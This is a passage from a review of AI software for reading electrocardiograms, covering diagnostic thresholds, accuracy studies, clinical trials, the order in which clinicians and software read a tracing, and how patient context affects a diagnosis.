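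The network gives each condition its own probability, so the outputs need not add up to one, unlike those of Pipberger's later programs. A patient can score 0.9 for atrial fibrillation and 0.8 for a heart attack, and may have both. Sau and Ng also recommend testing the finished network on ECGs that were not used to develop it, ideally including some from a different population.

The probabilities these programs give are not always accurate. Champetier, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested AiTiA MI, a Korean program that estimates the chance of a heart attack, on 12,630 patients with chest pain in European emergency departments (*External validation of an artificial intelligence–based ECG algorithm for the early diagnosis*). When the program estimated a chance above 20%, the share of patients who were actually having a heart attack tended to be lower than the estimate.

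### Moving the threshold

Lindow and colleagues ran Queen of Hearts on the first ECGs of 24,511 people who had come to five Swedish emergency departments with chest pain. Of these, 467 had an occlusion, meaning a coronary artery that had suddenly become blocked or nearly blocked. The number that the program finds depends on the threshold:

| Threshold | Occlusions found | Occlusions missed | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
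|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 300 | 167 | 818 | 27% |
| 0.10 | 284 | 183 | 585 | 33% |
| 0.20 | 268 | 199 | 428 | 39% |
| 0.50 | 243 | 224 | 237 | 51% |

The program's default threshold is 0.5. Lowering it to 0.1 finds 41 more occlusions but adds 348 false alarms, or between eight and nine for each extra patient found. The change is worthwhile if missing an occlusion is at least nine times as bad as a false alarm. Lowering the threshold further to 0.05 adds about 15 false alarms for each extra patient found. Even at 0.05, the program misses more than a third of the occlusions, presumably because those patients' first tracings showed too little sign of the blockage.

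At the default threshold, 133 of the 237 false alarms came from patients who were having a heart attack without an occlusion. These patients also needed treatment, though usually less urgently.

The company that sets the threshold makes this trade-off before any doctor sees the ECG. One 62-year-old man in the Swedish data had an occlusion and scored 0.49. A yes-or-no display would have shown his doctor a no, because his score was 0.01 below the threshold. The conventional program printed "Septal ST elevation, consider acute infarct" on the same ECG.

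Software can also use two thresholds and name no diagnosis between them. AiTiA MI rules out a heart attack below 2% and rules one in at 41.8% or above, which left about two-thirds of the European patients in a middle group for further tests. A threshold may work less well on new patients. Champetier and colleagues chose a threshold of 79% in their first group so that 70% of the alarms for STEMI or occlusion would be correct, but in their second group only 58.5% were.

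### Two weeks of heartbeats

Naming the condition works well for long recordings. A patient with palpitations may wear a recorder for two weeks, and no doctor has time to look at every beat. Technicians use older software to go through the recording and pick out episodes for a physician to read.

In *Artificial intelligence for direct-to-physician reporting of ambulatory electrocardiography*, Johnson, Zadrozniak and colleagues (2025) asked whether a program called DeepRhythmAI could replace technicians in analysing ambulatory ECGs. They ran it on recordings from 14,606 American patients, lasting 14 days on average, which 167 certified technicians had already analysed in their ordinary work. They randomly selected 5,235 short strips containing rhythms that the program or the technicians had identified. Panels of three experts, mostly cardiologists, labelled the strips beat by beat without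 seeing the program's or the technicians' findings.

For critical arrhythmias, the program's sensitivity was 98.6% and the technicians' was 80.3%. The program missed a diagnosis in 3.2 of every 1,000 patients, and the technicians missed one in 44.3. The program also raised more false alarms, and how many more depended on the rhythm:

| Critical arrhythmia | Sensitivity: AI | Sensitivity: technicians | Correct reports: AI | Correct reports: technicians |
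|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atrial fibrillation, 30 seconds or more | 99.1% | 90.5% | 82.3% | 88.9% |
| Other fast rhythm starting above the ventricles, 30 seconds or more | 97.3% | 62.9% | 70.6% | 65.8% |
| Fast rhythm from the ventricles, 10 seconds or more | 98.0% | 64.4% | 27.2% | 67.7% |
| Pause of 3.5 seconds or more | 100% | 80.6% | 65.7% | 91.2% |
| Complete block between atria and ventricles | 96.4% | 52.6% | 51.2% | 76.3% |

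When the program reported a sustained fast rhythm from the ventricles, which can be deadly, it was wrong nearly three times in four. Across all critical arrhythmias, it raised one false alarm for every six recordings, compared with one for every 14 for the technicians. For every 1,000 patients, the program would produce roughly 100 more false alarms and 40 fewer missed diagnoses than the technicians.

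This trade-off is probably worthwhile, because the tracing itself defines these diagnoses and a physician can check an alarm by reading a short strip. The program also picks out those strips from two weeks of recording, so part of its value comes from showing the physician where to look, as a very good mark would.

But the physician would see only the episodes the program had selected, so nobody would catch what it missed. The true number of misses may also be higher than reported, because an arrhythmia counted as missed only if the other method had found it. The program's maker, Medicalgorithmics, employed three of the authors, curated the data and performed the statistical analyses. It also paid consulting fees to Johnson, who designed the study before receiving them.

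### Heart attacks that the usual rule misses

Heart attacks are confirmed by evidence outside the ECG, but the usual rule for emergency treatment relies on an ECG finding, namely a large enough ST elevation in two neighbouring leads. A blocked artery doesn't always raise the ST segment that far, so some cardiologists prefer the term "occlusion myocardial infarction", which refers to the blockage rather than an ECG pattern.

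Among the Swedish patients, the ST-elevation rule detected 107 of the 467 occlusions (23%), and Queen of Hearts detected 243 (52%). The program detected 143 of the 360 occlusions the rule missed, and missed seven that the rule detected. About half of its alarms were correct, compared with 17% of the rule's.

This result weakens the argument from 100 patients with nearly the same ST elevation, because tracings that look alike to a doctor may differ in ways a network can use. In the study, a 68-year-old woman's tracing did not meet the rule, and the conventional program attributed it to early repolarisation. Queen of Hearts gave it a score of 0.93, and she had an occlusion. Software that marked only ST elevation would have shown her doctor little. The argument still holds where the signal doesn't separate the two groups, which may be true of many of the 224 occlusions the program missed.

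The comparison probably makes the program look somewhat better than it is. A computer applied the ST-elevation rule, and no doctor read the tracings for signs the rule leaves out. Three of the nine authors hold shares in Powerful Medical, although the company ran the program without knowing the diagnoses. The patients were hard to diagnose by any method, because ambulances had already taken many of the obvious cases straight to treatment.

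The share of occlusions that such software finds varies widely between studies. *Artificial Intelligence in Acute Coronary Syndromes* cites an international evaluation in which the software found about 81%, against 33% for the ST-elevation rule. *External validation of the PMcardio AI-ECG model for detecting occlusion myocardial infarction* (2026), a Portuguese study, reports 58.9%, similar to the figure for experienced cardiologists. *Performance of Artificial Intelligence–Powered ECG Analysis in Suspected ST-Segment Elevation Myocardial Infarction* reports 93.8% for heart attacks with an identifiable culprit artery, but doctors had already called the catheterisation team for every patient, so the tracings were presumably clearer than those from everyone who came to a Swedish hospital with chest pain.

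Better naming might also spare people an unnecessary procedure. The American College of Cardiology's *AI ECG Better Detects Severe Heart Attacks in Emergency Setting* (2025) describes an American registry of 1,032 patients for whom hospitals had called the team. Of these, 601 had a STEMI and 431 had something else. Queen of Hearts identified 553 of the STEMIs, compared with 427 for standard triage. *Artificial Intelligence for Cardiac Ischemia Detection* reports that the program would have cut false activations from 41.8% of all patients to 7.9%. The researchers ran the program afterwards, so the reduction is an estimate that assumes doctors would have followed it every time. The registry also leaves out anyone whose heart attack nobody suspected.

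Software does less well when the task is to name any heart attack, including those without a blocked artery. In the two groups that Champetier and colleagues studied, AiTiA MI had AUROCs of 0.78 and 0.84. A single blood test for troponin, a protein that leaks from damaged heart muscle, scored 0.94 and 0.93. Emergency doctors who had seen the patient, the ECG and the first troponin result scored 0.86 in the one group where the researchers recorded their judgement. For STEMI alone, the program reached 0.94. A diagnosis based on the tracing seems most trustworthy for the heart attacks that change the tracing most, which also need the fastest treatment.

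In September 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration accepted this use by clearing an AI tool for heart attacks that are hard to detect (Yesil, 2026, *FDA clears AI to spot hidden heart attacks*).

### Whether patients get treated sooner

Few studies have shown doctors the AI's named diagnosis during real emergencies. *Artificial intelligence-enabled electrocardiography from scientific research to clinical application* found only 11 prospective trials of AI on ECGs across all conditions.

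The best known is ARISE, a trial in Taiwan that randomly assigned 43,234 patients to care with or without AI alerts for STEMI. The main measure was door-to-balloon time, from hospital arrival to the opening of the artery. The median was 82 minutes with the alerts and 96 without, and 89.5% of the alerts were correct, according to *AI Applications in Electrocardiography for Ischemic and Structural Heart Disease*. The timing comparison included only 77 patients in one group and 68 in the other. The group with alerts also had fewer cardiac deaths (an odds ratio of 0.73), but saving 14 minutes for so few people could hardly explain a difference across the whole trial. The analysis did not keep every patient in their originally assigned group, which may have favoured the alerts.

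*Real-Time Integration of an AI-Based ECG Interpretation System in the Emergency Department* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested a program called ECG Buddy in Busan, South Korea. On alternate days throughout 2024, doctors saw the program's output as soon as an ECG was recorded. On the other days they worked without it. Average door-to-balloon time was 40 minutes on the AI days and 47 on the others. Among patients without the typical chest pain or breathlessness, time to treatment was 42 minutes with the AI and 57 without it. About 17% of patients died in hospital in both groups. Alternating days is a weaker design than randomisation because staff know which kind of day it is.

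The software in Busan also raised more false alarms than the doctors. It recognised 96.7% of STEMIs on the tracings, compared with 68.3% for doctors working alone, but its specificity was lower, at 75.9% against 84.5%. Among 1,000 patients without a STEMI, it would wrongly flag 241 and the doctors 155. The study judged both against the consensus of five emergency specialists, who saw only the tracings and not angiograms.

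A much larger trial, DIFOCCULT-3, enrolled 6,000 patients at 18 hospitals in Turkey. Powerful Medical, whose program the trial used, says that patients with occlusions received treatment nearly five hours sooner in the AI-assisted group. That difference is plausible for patients whom the ST-elevation rule misses, since they may otherwise wait until the next day. But the trial compared two whole approaches to heart attacks. *The new occlusive/non-occlusive MI paradigm to remedy the failure of high risk* (2026) describes the newer approach as combining AI with clinical judgement, subtle ECG changes, blood tests and, when necessary, imaging. It is therefore impossible to say how much of the gain came from the software. The trial's main outcome is death or readmission within a year.

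Another randomised trial, listed by Syfrah, should come closer to isolating the software's effect. It tests AI reading in patients with a suspected heart attack who do not meet the ST-elevation rule, and measures the time to treatment and the amount of heart muscle lost.

### An answer without reasons

The most common objection to classifiers is that they are black boxes. AiTiA MI gives a probability without showing which part of the ECG produced it, and Champetier and colleagues think this may limit its use on its own. Some programs give a little more information, such as the one tested by Hellerman, Wang and colleagues (2026) in *Detecting Occlusion Myocardial Infarction with an AI-Powered ECG Model*, which also shows the parts of the ECG that led to its result.

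Sau and Ng answer the objection that software should explain its diagnoses. They point out that doctors already use treatments nobody fully understands, because trials have shown that they work, and that doctors often can't explain their own decisions either. Insisting on an explanation could also restrict software to the patterns people already know. These arguments are strongest in urgent care, where the doctor has only minutes to read an explanation and an angiogram will soon show whether the artery is blocked anyway. Most of the Manchester clinicians also considered accuracy more important than explanation.

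Accuracy can replace explanation only if someone has measured it on similar patients. AiTiA MI had an AUROC of 0.91 in Korea, well above its European results. Sau and Ng describe chest X-ray networks that had learned to use a marker for portable machines, which usually meant a sicker patient. A network like that can look accurate at one hospital and fail at the next. An explanation might reveal the problem, but testing the network at the second hospital would reveal it too.

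Average accuracy is less helpful for judging an individual patient. Nearly half of the Queen of Hearts alarms in Sweden falsely indicated an occlusion, and the score alone does not show whether a particular alarm is correct. The doctor has to check that using the symptoms, a repeat ECG, an ultrasound scan or the troponin result.

Most of these studies also measured the software by itself. No treating doctor saw its output in the Swedish, European or American registry data. Doctors in Busan did see it, but the accuracy figures there compare doctors alone with the program alone. If the doctors had followed the program every time, they would have caught nearly all the STEMIs but raised many more false alarms. The seven minutes saved suggest that they followed it at least sometimes, but we don't know whether they could tell when it was wrong.

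## The case for combining the two or changing the order

In the designs described so far, the software reads the ECG and the clinician reacts to its output. Some researchers think the form of that output matters less than when it appears and who does which step of the reading. Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues (2023), in *Rams, Hounds and White Boxes*, use the term "collaboration protocol" for what the software produces, who uses it and in what order. A named diagnosis might do little harm, for example, if it appears only after the clinician has written down a reading.

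### The clinician marks and the software names

Cairns, Bond and colleagues (2017), in *A decision support system and rule-based algorithm to augment the human interpretation*, had the clinician find the abnormalities. They reasoned that people are better at recognising patterns in a noisy tracing, while computers are better at checking observations against a long list of rules.

The Interactive Progressive-based Interpretation system leads the clinician through the tracing with questions and prompts. The clinician enters the features, measurements and state of each segment. A "differential diagnoses algorithm" then compares these entries with the stored criteria for each condition and suggests every condition that meets at least half of its criteria. The clinician makes the final diagnosis, and the system offers several suggestions to keep the clinician from fixing on one too early.

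Forty-nine people, including junior doctors and physiology students, were each meant to read five ECGs in the ordinary way and five with the system, but not everyone finished. They were right 51% of the time with the system and 43% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.19). Reading an ECG took ten and a half minutes on average with the system and under two minutes without it. People got about two minutes faster with practice, but they were still far too slow for a patient with chest pain.

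The suggestions may not have helped. The paper breaks down 139 readings by how many diagnoses the algorithm suggested. The correct diagnosis was among the suggestions in only 53 (38%), and the readers were right in 58 (42%), no better than without the system. The paper doesn't explain how this fits with the 51%. Readers using an earlier version that asked the questions but suggested no diagnoses had been about as accurate overall, though they were different participants. If the system does help, it may do so by making people read the tracing methodically.

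The algorithm also depends on what the clinician enters, so someone who overlooks a raised ST segment will probably not get "STEMI" as a suggestion. The system did not take the height of the QRS complex as an input, so it could not properly apply the criteria for left ventricular hypertrophy. Cairns and colleagues propose letting software make some of the measurements, which would save time but leave part of the reading to the machine again. As tested, the system does more than any other design here to make clinicians form their own reading, because it shows no diagnosis until they have described the tracing.

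### A diagnosis with a stated certainty

A much smaller change is to keep the named diagnosis and print its estimated certainty. ECG machines already mark some diagnoses as uncertain with words such as "possible" and "consider". In *SPICED-ACS*, Knoery, Bond and colleagues tested whether showing certainty as a percentage would make clinicians less likely to follow a wrong diagnosis.

In 2019, 91 clinicians, from cardiology doctors to ambulance staff, read 36 ECGs online and said whether each showed a STEMI. Twelve showed one, 12 were normal and 12 were borderline. Every ECG came with the same story of a sweating 45-year-old man with sudden chest pain. For most ECGs, the researchers also made up a figure for the computer's certainty of a STEMI and showed it to the clinicians.

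The paper concludes that showing a certainty figure improved accuracy, but its own counts point the other way. Clinicians were right in 1,868 of 2,535 readings with a figure (74%) and 574 of 727 without one (79%). The odds ratios it reports for each level of certainty imply these results:

| Certainty of STEMI shown | Readings | Share correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 727 | 79% |
| Low (0–20%) | 815 | 81% |
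| Medium (30–60%) | 906 | 75% |
| High (80–100%) | 814 | 65% |

A high figure roughly halved the odds of a correct reading. This looks like automation bias, because two-thirds of the ECGs did not show a STEMI, so a high figure was probably wrong more often than right. But Knoery and colleagues found that readings were almost equally accurate whether the figure was correct or incorrect, which is hard to reconcile with automation bias.

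The lower accuracy may be partly due to the ECGs themselves. The numbers of readings are almost exact multiples of 91, which suggests that everyone saw the same nine ECGs with a high figure and the same eight with none. If those nine were harder to read, accuracy would have been lower whatever the figure.

Made-up percentages also can't show how accurate ones would affect clinicians' judgement. If software printed "90%" only when it was right nine times in ten, clinicians would be sensible to give the figure a lot of weight. Real programs' percentages don't always match how often they are right, and AiTiA MI's didn't in Europe. Even an accurate percentage wouldn't show clinicians where to look on the tracing.

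### A name and its evidence together

Software could also name the condition and highlight the evidence for it. Nguyen, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *IECG*, trained a network to do both. The main obstacle was a lack of examples to learn from, because large ECG collections record the diagnosis but not where on the tracing the abnormality lies. Their solution was to have a program mark the abnormal regions using textbook rules:

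1. The program finds the P waves, QRS complexes and T waves.
2. It flags whatever breaks a standard limit, such as a PR interval over 200 milliseconds. If a P wave is missing, it flags the place where the wave should be.
3. It keeps only the flags that fit the diagnosis in the patient's report. For first degree heart block, it keeps the long PR interval and discards a change in the ST segment.
4. The network divides each ECG into 1,200 pieces, each a tenth of a second of one lead, and gives each piece a share of its "attention", a weight for how much the piece contributes to the result. Training penalises the network when these shares differ from the flags.

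The penalty is the sum of p × log(p / a) over all the pieces, where p is the share that the flags assign to a piece and a is the share of its attention that the network gives it. If the rules flag four pieces, each has a p of 0.25. The penalty is then zero for a network that gives each of the four a quarter of its attention, and log 300, or about 5.7, for one that spreads its attention evenly over all 1,200 pieces.

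Nguyen and colleagues tested the highlights on 190 abnormal ECGs on which two cardiologists had outlined the abnormal parts. The AUROC for locating those parts was 75.6%, compared with 71.6% for the Shanghai group's anomaly detector. Removing the attention penalty lowered Nguyen's figure to 61.3% but hardly changed the AUROC for naming the conditions, which went from 89.1% to 89.4%. A network can name conditions well without attending to the parts a cardiologist would point to, and training it to attend to them seems to reduce its accuracy in naming conditions very little.

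The highlights may still not show everything the network used. When the researchers deleted the parts of the tracing with the most attention, the network kept more of its diagnostic performance than any rival did, so it presumably also used other parts. The network also produces only one map per ECG, so if a patient has both atrial fibrillation and a heart attack, the map combines the evidence for both, and the reader has to work out which highlight belongs to which diagnosis. Because the training marks came from textbook rules, the network may also be poor at highlighting the subtle signs of a blocked artery that those rules leave out.

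No clinicians took part in the tests, so we don't know whether a name with highlights leads to better decisions than either alone.

### Sorting by urgency

Software can also report only how soon a cardiologist should look at the ECG, without marking abnormalities or naming a diagnosis. DELTAnet, a network from University Medical Center Utrecht, classifies each ECG as normal, abnormal but not acute, subacute, or acute. Its developers trained it on 336,835 physician-annotated recordings, according to *Automatic Triage of 12‐Lead ECGs Using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*.

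van de Leur, van Sleuwen and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic triage of twelve-lead electrocardiograms using deep convolutional neural networks*, ran it on 1,013 ECGs from the hospital's emergency room and other non-cardiology departments. They compared its classes with the patients' final diagnoses. DELTAnet found 96% of the acute cases, but only 27% of the ECGs it called acute really were, or about 22 of 82. It gave too high a class to 9.6% of patients, compared with 15% for GE's 12SL program.

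Leaving out the diagnosis did not solve the problem of missing patient context. DELTAnet classed 47 non-acute ECGs as acute, and 39 of these showed ST abnormalities in patients who turned out not to have acute ischaemia. Of the patients it classed as acute, 27 had not needed a cardiologist's advice, and 15 of those already had the abnormality on earlier ECGs. "Acute" is a judgement about the patient, even though it names no disease. It is also harder to check than a mark or a named diagnosis, because it doesn't give the doctor a lead to look at or a condition to consider. Van de Leur and colleagues hope to show the ECG features behind each class, which would bring the design closer to marking.

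A false alarm here does relatively little harm, since a cardiologist just looks at the tracing sooner. The "normal" class needs more care, because under the researchers' plan cardiologists would stop over-reading the ECGs that DELTAnet calls normal. Cardiologists at the hospital now over-read every ECG from these departments, usually within 24 hours. DELTAnet called 529 ECGs normal, just over half the total, and the researchers found none that would have led a cardiologist to overlook a patient. But 34 of these patients had their tests or treatment changed after a cardiologist's advice, and five had a cardiac procedure, generally because of their symptoms or history. A "normal" label would be dangerous if it discouraged doctors from asking for that advice.

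The saving in work could be very large. *AI‐ECG for Normal ECG Detection in a Large‐Scale Telehealth Network*, by Ribeiro, Abreu and colleagues, describes a Brazilian service that analyses about 7,000 ECGs a day, most of them normal. They used 10,369 ECGs from the live service to test a neural network that picks out the normal ones. As in Utrecht, the doctors did not see the output, so neither study shows how urgency labels affect a clinician's judgement.

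### Reading before or after the software

Cabitza and colleagues compared a human-first order, in which the clinician reads the ECG before seeing the software's diagnosis, with an AI-first order, in which the diagnosis appears together with the ECG. The AI-first order worked better, contrary to their expectation. Many people would also expect the human-first order to work better, because a wrong diagnosis from the software can't influence a reading that the clinician has already written down.

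Twenty-five residents and 19 specialists in cardiology at the University Hospital of Siena read 20 ECGs from an online collection, each with a brief description of the case. The "AI" was a simulation that gave the right diagnosis for 14 of the 20. A cardiologist wrote an explanation for each diagnosis, but the readers were told that the AI had produced it. Eight of the explanations were deliberately wrong or not quite to the point. The first five cases all had a correct diagnosis and a correct explanation, so that early mistakes would not put readers off.

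The researchers assigned the readers to two groups at random:

- The 21 human-first readers wrote down a diagnosis, saw the AI's diagnosis and could revise their own. They then read the explanation and gave a final answer.
- The 23 AI-first readers saw the AI's diagnosis from the start and gave their own. They then read the explanation and could revise their answer.

| Stage | Less experienced readers | More experienced readers |
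|---|---|---|
| Human-first, before seeing the AI's diagnosis | 45% | 66% |
| Human-first, after the diagnosis | 63% | 68% |
| Human-first, after the explanation | 67% | 69% |
| AI-first, with the diagnosis | 83% | 82% |
| AI-first, after the explanation | 82% | 82% |

The human-first readers ended up slightly below the AI's 70%, so they would have done better by copying its diagnoses. The AI-first readers scored 82%, or about 16.4 of the 20 cases, while the AI was right on only 14. Even if they accepted all 14 correct diagnoses, they must have corrected about two or three of the six wrong ones. The brief case descriptions may have helped them do so.

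This complicates the case for having clinicians read first. Writing down an answer is supposed to keep the AI's diagnosis from anchoring them, but in this experiment they may have become anchored to their own answer. The more experienced human-first readers gained only two points from seeing the AI's diagnosis. Cabitza and colleagues suggest that doctors defend an answer once they have given it, and that the AI's diagnosis can replace a first gut reaction, leaving the doctor free to examine that diagnosis critically. The experiment did not test either idea.

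The true effect may be smaller than this. The AI-first readers never gave an unaided answer, so their starting skill is unknown. Random assignment makes a large difference in skill between the groups unlikely, but with just over 20 people in each it doesn't rule one out. Some readers also seem to have skipped cases, since the paper counts 1,352 responses and 44 complete questionnaires would apparently have produced 2,180. If a reader stopped early, the first five cases, where the AI was always right, would make up a larger share of that reader's answers. If more of the AI-first readers stopped early, that would have raised their group's score.

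The same paper reports a similar experiment in which 12 radiologists read knee scans with an AI that was right 80% of the time. Without explanations, the order hardly mattered, with accuracy at 84% to 85% for human-first reading and 81% to 85% for AI-first. *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026), which also studied diagnosis outside ECG reading, found that physicians improved substantially whether they used the AI during their own reasoning or after it. The large advantage for AI-first reading may be specific to ECGs or to the one group of readers who showed it.

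### When explanations persuade

The explanations in Siena described in words much of what a marking system would mark. For atrial fibrillation, for example, the explanation listed absent P waves and irregular QRS complexes. Readers could check these features against the tracing, which should have helped them tell the AI's right diagnoses from its wrong ones.

Reading the explanation barely changed accuracy in the AI-first group. The human-first group gained between one and four points, which was not statistically significant. The human-first readers also became more prone to automation bias, as they were less likely to keep a correct answer after reading the explanation when the AI was wrong.

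*Painting the Black Box White* (2023), a second paper on the same readers, offers a possible reason. The readers rated each explanation for clarity, appropriateness and usefulness, and gave wrong explanations about the same ratings as right ones. Readers who gave higher ratings also changed their diagnoses more often after reading the explanations. Most of these changes were improvements, and they were most common when both the explanation and the software's diagnosis were correct. But readers who can't tell a right explanation from a wrong one have little protection when the software is wrong.

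Highlights may have the same problem. In the knee experiment, the explanation was a coloured map showing which parts of the scan had most influenced the AI. Among the less experienced radiologists who read first, accuracy was 84% with the diagnosis alone and 73% with the map added. The groups were too small for this difference to be statistically significant. Cabitza and colleagues use the term "white-box paradox" for explanations that are meant to make software more transparent but have no effect or make decisions worse.

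Marks may still be useful on ECGs despite these results. The Siena readers saw the explanation only after they had seen a named diagnosis and given at least one answer, so it had little chance to help. They might have used the findings differently if they had seen them without a named diagnosis.

### Sending disagreements to a second reader

In November 2025 the same group (Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues) published a wider comparison, *Five Degrees of Separation*. It includes a design in which the clinician never sees the AI's answer. If the clinician and the AI agree, their diagnosis stands. If they disagree, a second clinician reads the case independently, and the majority decides.

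| Arrangement | ECG | Knee scans | Spine X-rays | Endoscopy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's advice shown with the case | 82% | 84% | not tested | not tested |
| Clinician first, then AI | 66% | 77% | 88% | 80% |
| Second reader if they disagree | 63% | 87% | 89% | 85% |
| Clinician alone | 54% | 76% | 79% | 77% |
| AI alone | 70% | 80% | 78% | 82% |

Showing the advice with the case worked best for ECGs, and using a second reader worked best in the other three settings. But in two of those three, nobody tested showing the advice with the case, and for X-rays the second reader's lead over human-first reading was within the margin of error. The ECG figures also come from the Siena readers, so the 82% does not confirm the earlier result.

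The second reader probably did badly on ECGs because the readers themselves were often wrong. Suppose clinicians are right with probability H and the AI with probability A, and that their errors are independent. The final answer is right if the first clinician and the AI are both right, or if only one of them is and the second clinician sides with that one:

accuracy = HA + (1 − H)AH + H(1 − A)H

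With H at 0.54 and A at 0.70, the formula gives 64%, close to the 63% in the table. A second reader who is right 54% of the time can't settle many disagreements correctly. If the readers were right 75% of the time, as cardiologists were in the pooled studies of ECG reading, the formula would give about 82%. That would equal the best result in Siena without anyone seeing the AI's answer. The result in a hospital is uncertain, because Cabitza and colleagues simulated the second reader by drawing another participant's answer at random.

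The designs also require different numbers of human decisions. For 100 ECGs, showing the advice with the case takes 100, and human-first reading takes 200 because the clinician decides twice on each ECG. The second-reader design would have taken about 139 in Siena, where the clinician and the AI disagreed on 39% of cases.

### What short accuracy tests leave out

Most research on these questions measures accuracy and speed. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* reviewed 140 studies, 88 of them on diagnosis. Of those 88, 67 compared clinicians working with and without AI, typically on accuracy and time. Such comparisons can show which arrangement gives the most correct answers in the short term, but they are much less able to show whether clinicians are still judging for themselves.

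Clinicians can even score higher by giving up their own judgement. Suppose the software is right on 95 of 100 ECGs. A doctor who copies every answer scores 95. Another doctor reads each tracing carefully and corrects four of the five errors, but also wrongly rejects eight correct answers, and so scores 91. Yet only the second doctor would offer any protection if the software started to fail.

The Siena AI was wrong on six of 20 cases, which may have kept the readers alert. Doctors who use a much more accurate program for years might stop looking for its mistakes. The readers also knew that no patient would come to harm, and nobody tested them again later without the AI. *Five Degrees of Separation* rates showing the advice with the case as riskier for skills than human-first reading, but the researchers judged this risk rather than measuring it.

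AI-first reading also makes any loss of skill hard to notice, because it leaves no record of what the clinician would have said alone. This is partly why Cabitza and colleagues recommend human-first reading when a hospital introduces AI, and at regular intervals afterwards, even though it was less accurate in their experiment. Showing the software's output only on request, as researchers in Würzburg have suggested, would provide a record of unaided judgement only if clinicians wrote down a reading before asking. A department could use the AI-first order for most ECGs and have clinicians read a random one in 20 before seeing the output. Over several years, those readings would show whether the clinicians' unaided accuracy was falling.

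## Whether an ECG without patient context can support a diagnosis

P17, the emergency doctor in the Manchester interviews, thought that a model which receives only the ECG signal can't give a clinically valid diagnosis. Spelled out as an argument for marking, the objection goes like this:

1. The software receives the tracing and little else.
2. Patients with different conditions can have the same tracing, and only information from elsewhere tells them apart.
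3. So software that names a condition will be wrong about some of these patients, however well its developers train it.
4. A clinician has the missing information and diagnoses better because of it.
5. So the software should not name a condition.
6. It should mark what is abnormal instead.

Most current software receives little beyond the tracing. *Emerging Artificial Intelligence Tools*, a review of software for detecting structural heart disease, describes two large networks, rECHOmmend and EchoNext. Their developers used more than a million ECGs for each, and the only other data they added were the patient's age and sex.

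### The same tracing in different patients

In *What a Difference a History Makes*, Grauer describes an ECG whose interpretation depends on the patient. It was recorded at a sports medical for a healthy 20-year-old football player, and shows domed, slightly raised ST segments and T waves that point downwards in many leads. Grauer considers these changes almost certainly a normal variant in this player, but in an older adult with chest pain they might indicate a heart attack. Knowing the patient's background did not rule out thickened heart muscle. The QRS complexes were also large, so Grauer advised an ultrasound scan to check for it before the player took part in sport.

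An experiment with trainee cardiologists suggests how much accuracy a doctor can lose by having only the tracing. In *The Effect of Information Presentation Order on Residents’ Diagnostic Accuracy*, Tio, Carvalho Filho and colleagues (2022) gave 52 Dutch residents 12 written cases of chest pain. Some residents made a diagnosis from the ECG, then made another after reading the history. The rest started with the history. On a scale from 0 to 1, their accuracy averaged 0.49 with the ECG alone, 0.73 with the history alone and about 0.75 with both, in either order.

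The ECG added almost nothing for residents who already had the history. Seven of the 12 patients had a heart problem caused by poor blood supply, so a resident who gave that answer every time would have scored about 0.58, higher than the group scored from the tracings. But the researchers had chosen ambiguous cases and dropped any whose ECG or history seemed too clear. A neural network might also have extracted more from these tracings than the residents did, just as Queen of Hearts detected blocked arteries that the ST-elevation rule missed.

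The objection doesn't apply to diagnoses that the tracing itself defines, such as atrial fibrillation.

### How often a printed "STEMI" is right

Bayes' rule shows how much the missing information matters for a condition such as STEMI. It combines the test's sensitivity and specificity with the pre-test probability, p, which is how likely the condition was before the test:

chance that a "STEMI" output is right = (sensitivity × p) / (sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p))

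Suppose a program has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95%, and a hospital runs it on 1,000 patients. If 300 of them have a STEMI, the program flags 240 of them and 35 of the other 700. If only 10 have one, it flags 8 of them and about 50 of the other 990.

| Pre-test probability | Correct "STEMI" outputs per 1,000 patients | False "STEMI" outputs | Share of "STEMI" outputs that are right | Share of cleared patients who have a STEMI |
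|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 240 | 35 | 87% | 8% |
| 10% | 80 | 45 | 64% | 2% |
| 1% | 8 | 50 | 14% | 0.2% |

The program and its output are the same in every row, but a doctor who trusts "STEMI" equally in every patient group will be badly wrong in some of them. The last column shows that this also applies when the program prints nothing. About one in 12 of the high-risk patients it doesn't flag is having a STEMI.

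The calculation is simpler in odds. The program flags 80% of people with a STEMI and 5% of people without one, so a flag multiplies the odds of a STEMI by 80/5, or 16. Odds of 3 to 7 (30%) become 48 to 7 (about 87%), and odds of 1 to 99 (1%) become 16 to 99 (about 14%). The doctor estimates the starting odds from what they know about the patient, and the factor of 16 comes from the tracing. Software could print that factor and let the doctor apply it to the starting odds, though few doctors are likely to multiply odds in an emergency.

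This division is a simplification, because a program's sensitivity and specificity also vary between groups of patients. Healthy young men often have early repolarisation, for example, so a program that mislabels it as a heart attack will have lower specificity in this group. A "STEMI" output would be even less reliable for them than the 1% row suggests.

Even so, Bayes' rule shows that a condition named from the tracing can be more likely right than wrong. With a factor of 16, this is true of a "STEMI" output once the pre-test probability is above about 6%. A hospital could get above that level in some groups by using the program only on patients whose symptoms suggest a heart attack, which would give the program context without entering any data.

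A more specific program can also make up for a low pre-test probability. Only 1.9% of the Swedish patients with chest pain had a suddenly blocked artery. Queen of Hearts flagged 52% of them and about 1% of everyone else, so a flag multiplied the odds of a blocked artery by about 53, and half the flags were correct. In the same patients, about 24% of the illustrative program's flags would have been correct.

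So the argument is right that software that names conditions from the tracing will make some mistakes that more training can't remove. Whether it makes too many to justify naming conditions depends on the program, the patients and the consequences of a false alarm.

### What a history does to a human reader

The argument also assumes that clinicians diagnose better because they know the patient. Whether they do depends on what the history suggests.

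In *Impact of a clinical scenario on accuracy of electrocardiogram interpretation*, Hatala, Norman and Brooks (1999) tested 30 final-year medical students, 15 residents and 15 cardiologists on the same 10 ECGs. Each ECG came with no history or with a short history suggesting either the correct diagnosis or the most plausible wrong one. A correct history improved accuracy by 4% to 12%, depending on the level of training. A misleading history reduced it by 5% among cardiologists, 19% among students and 25% among residents.

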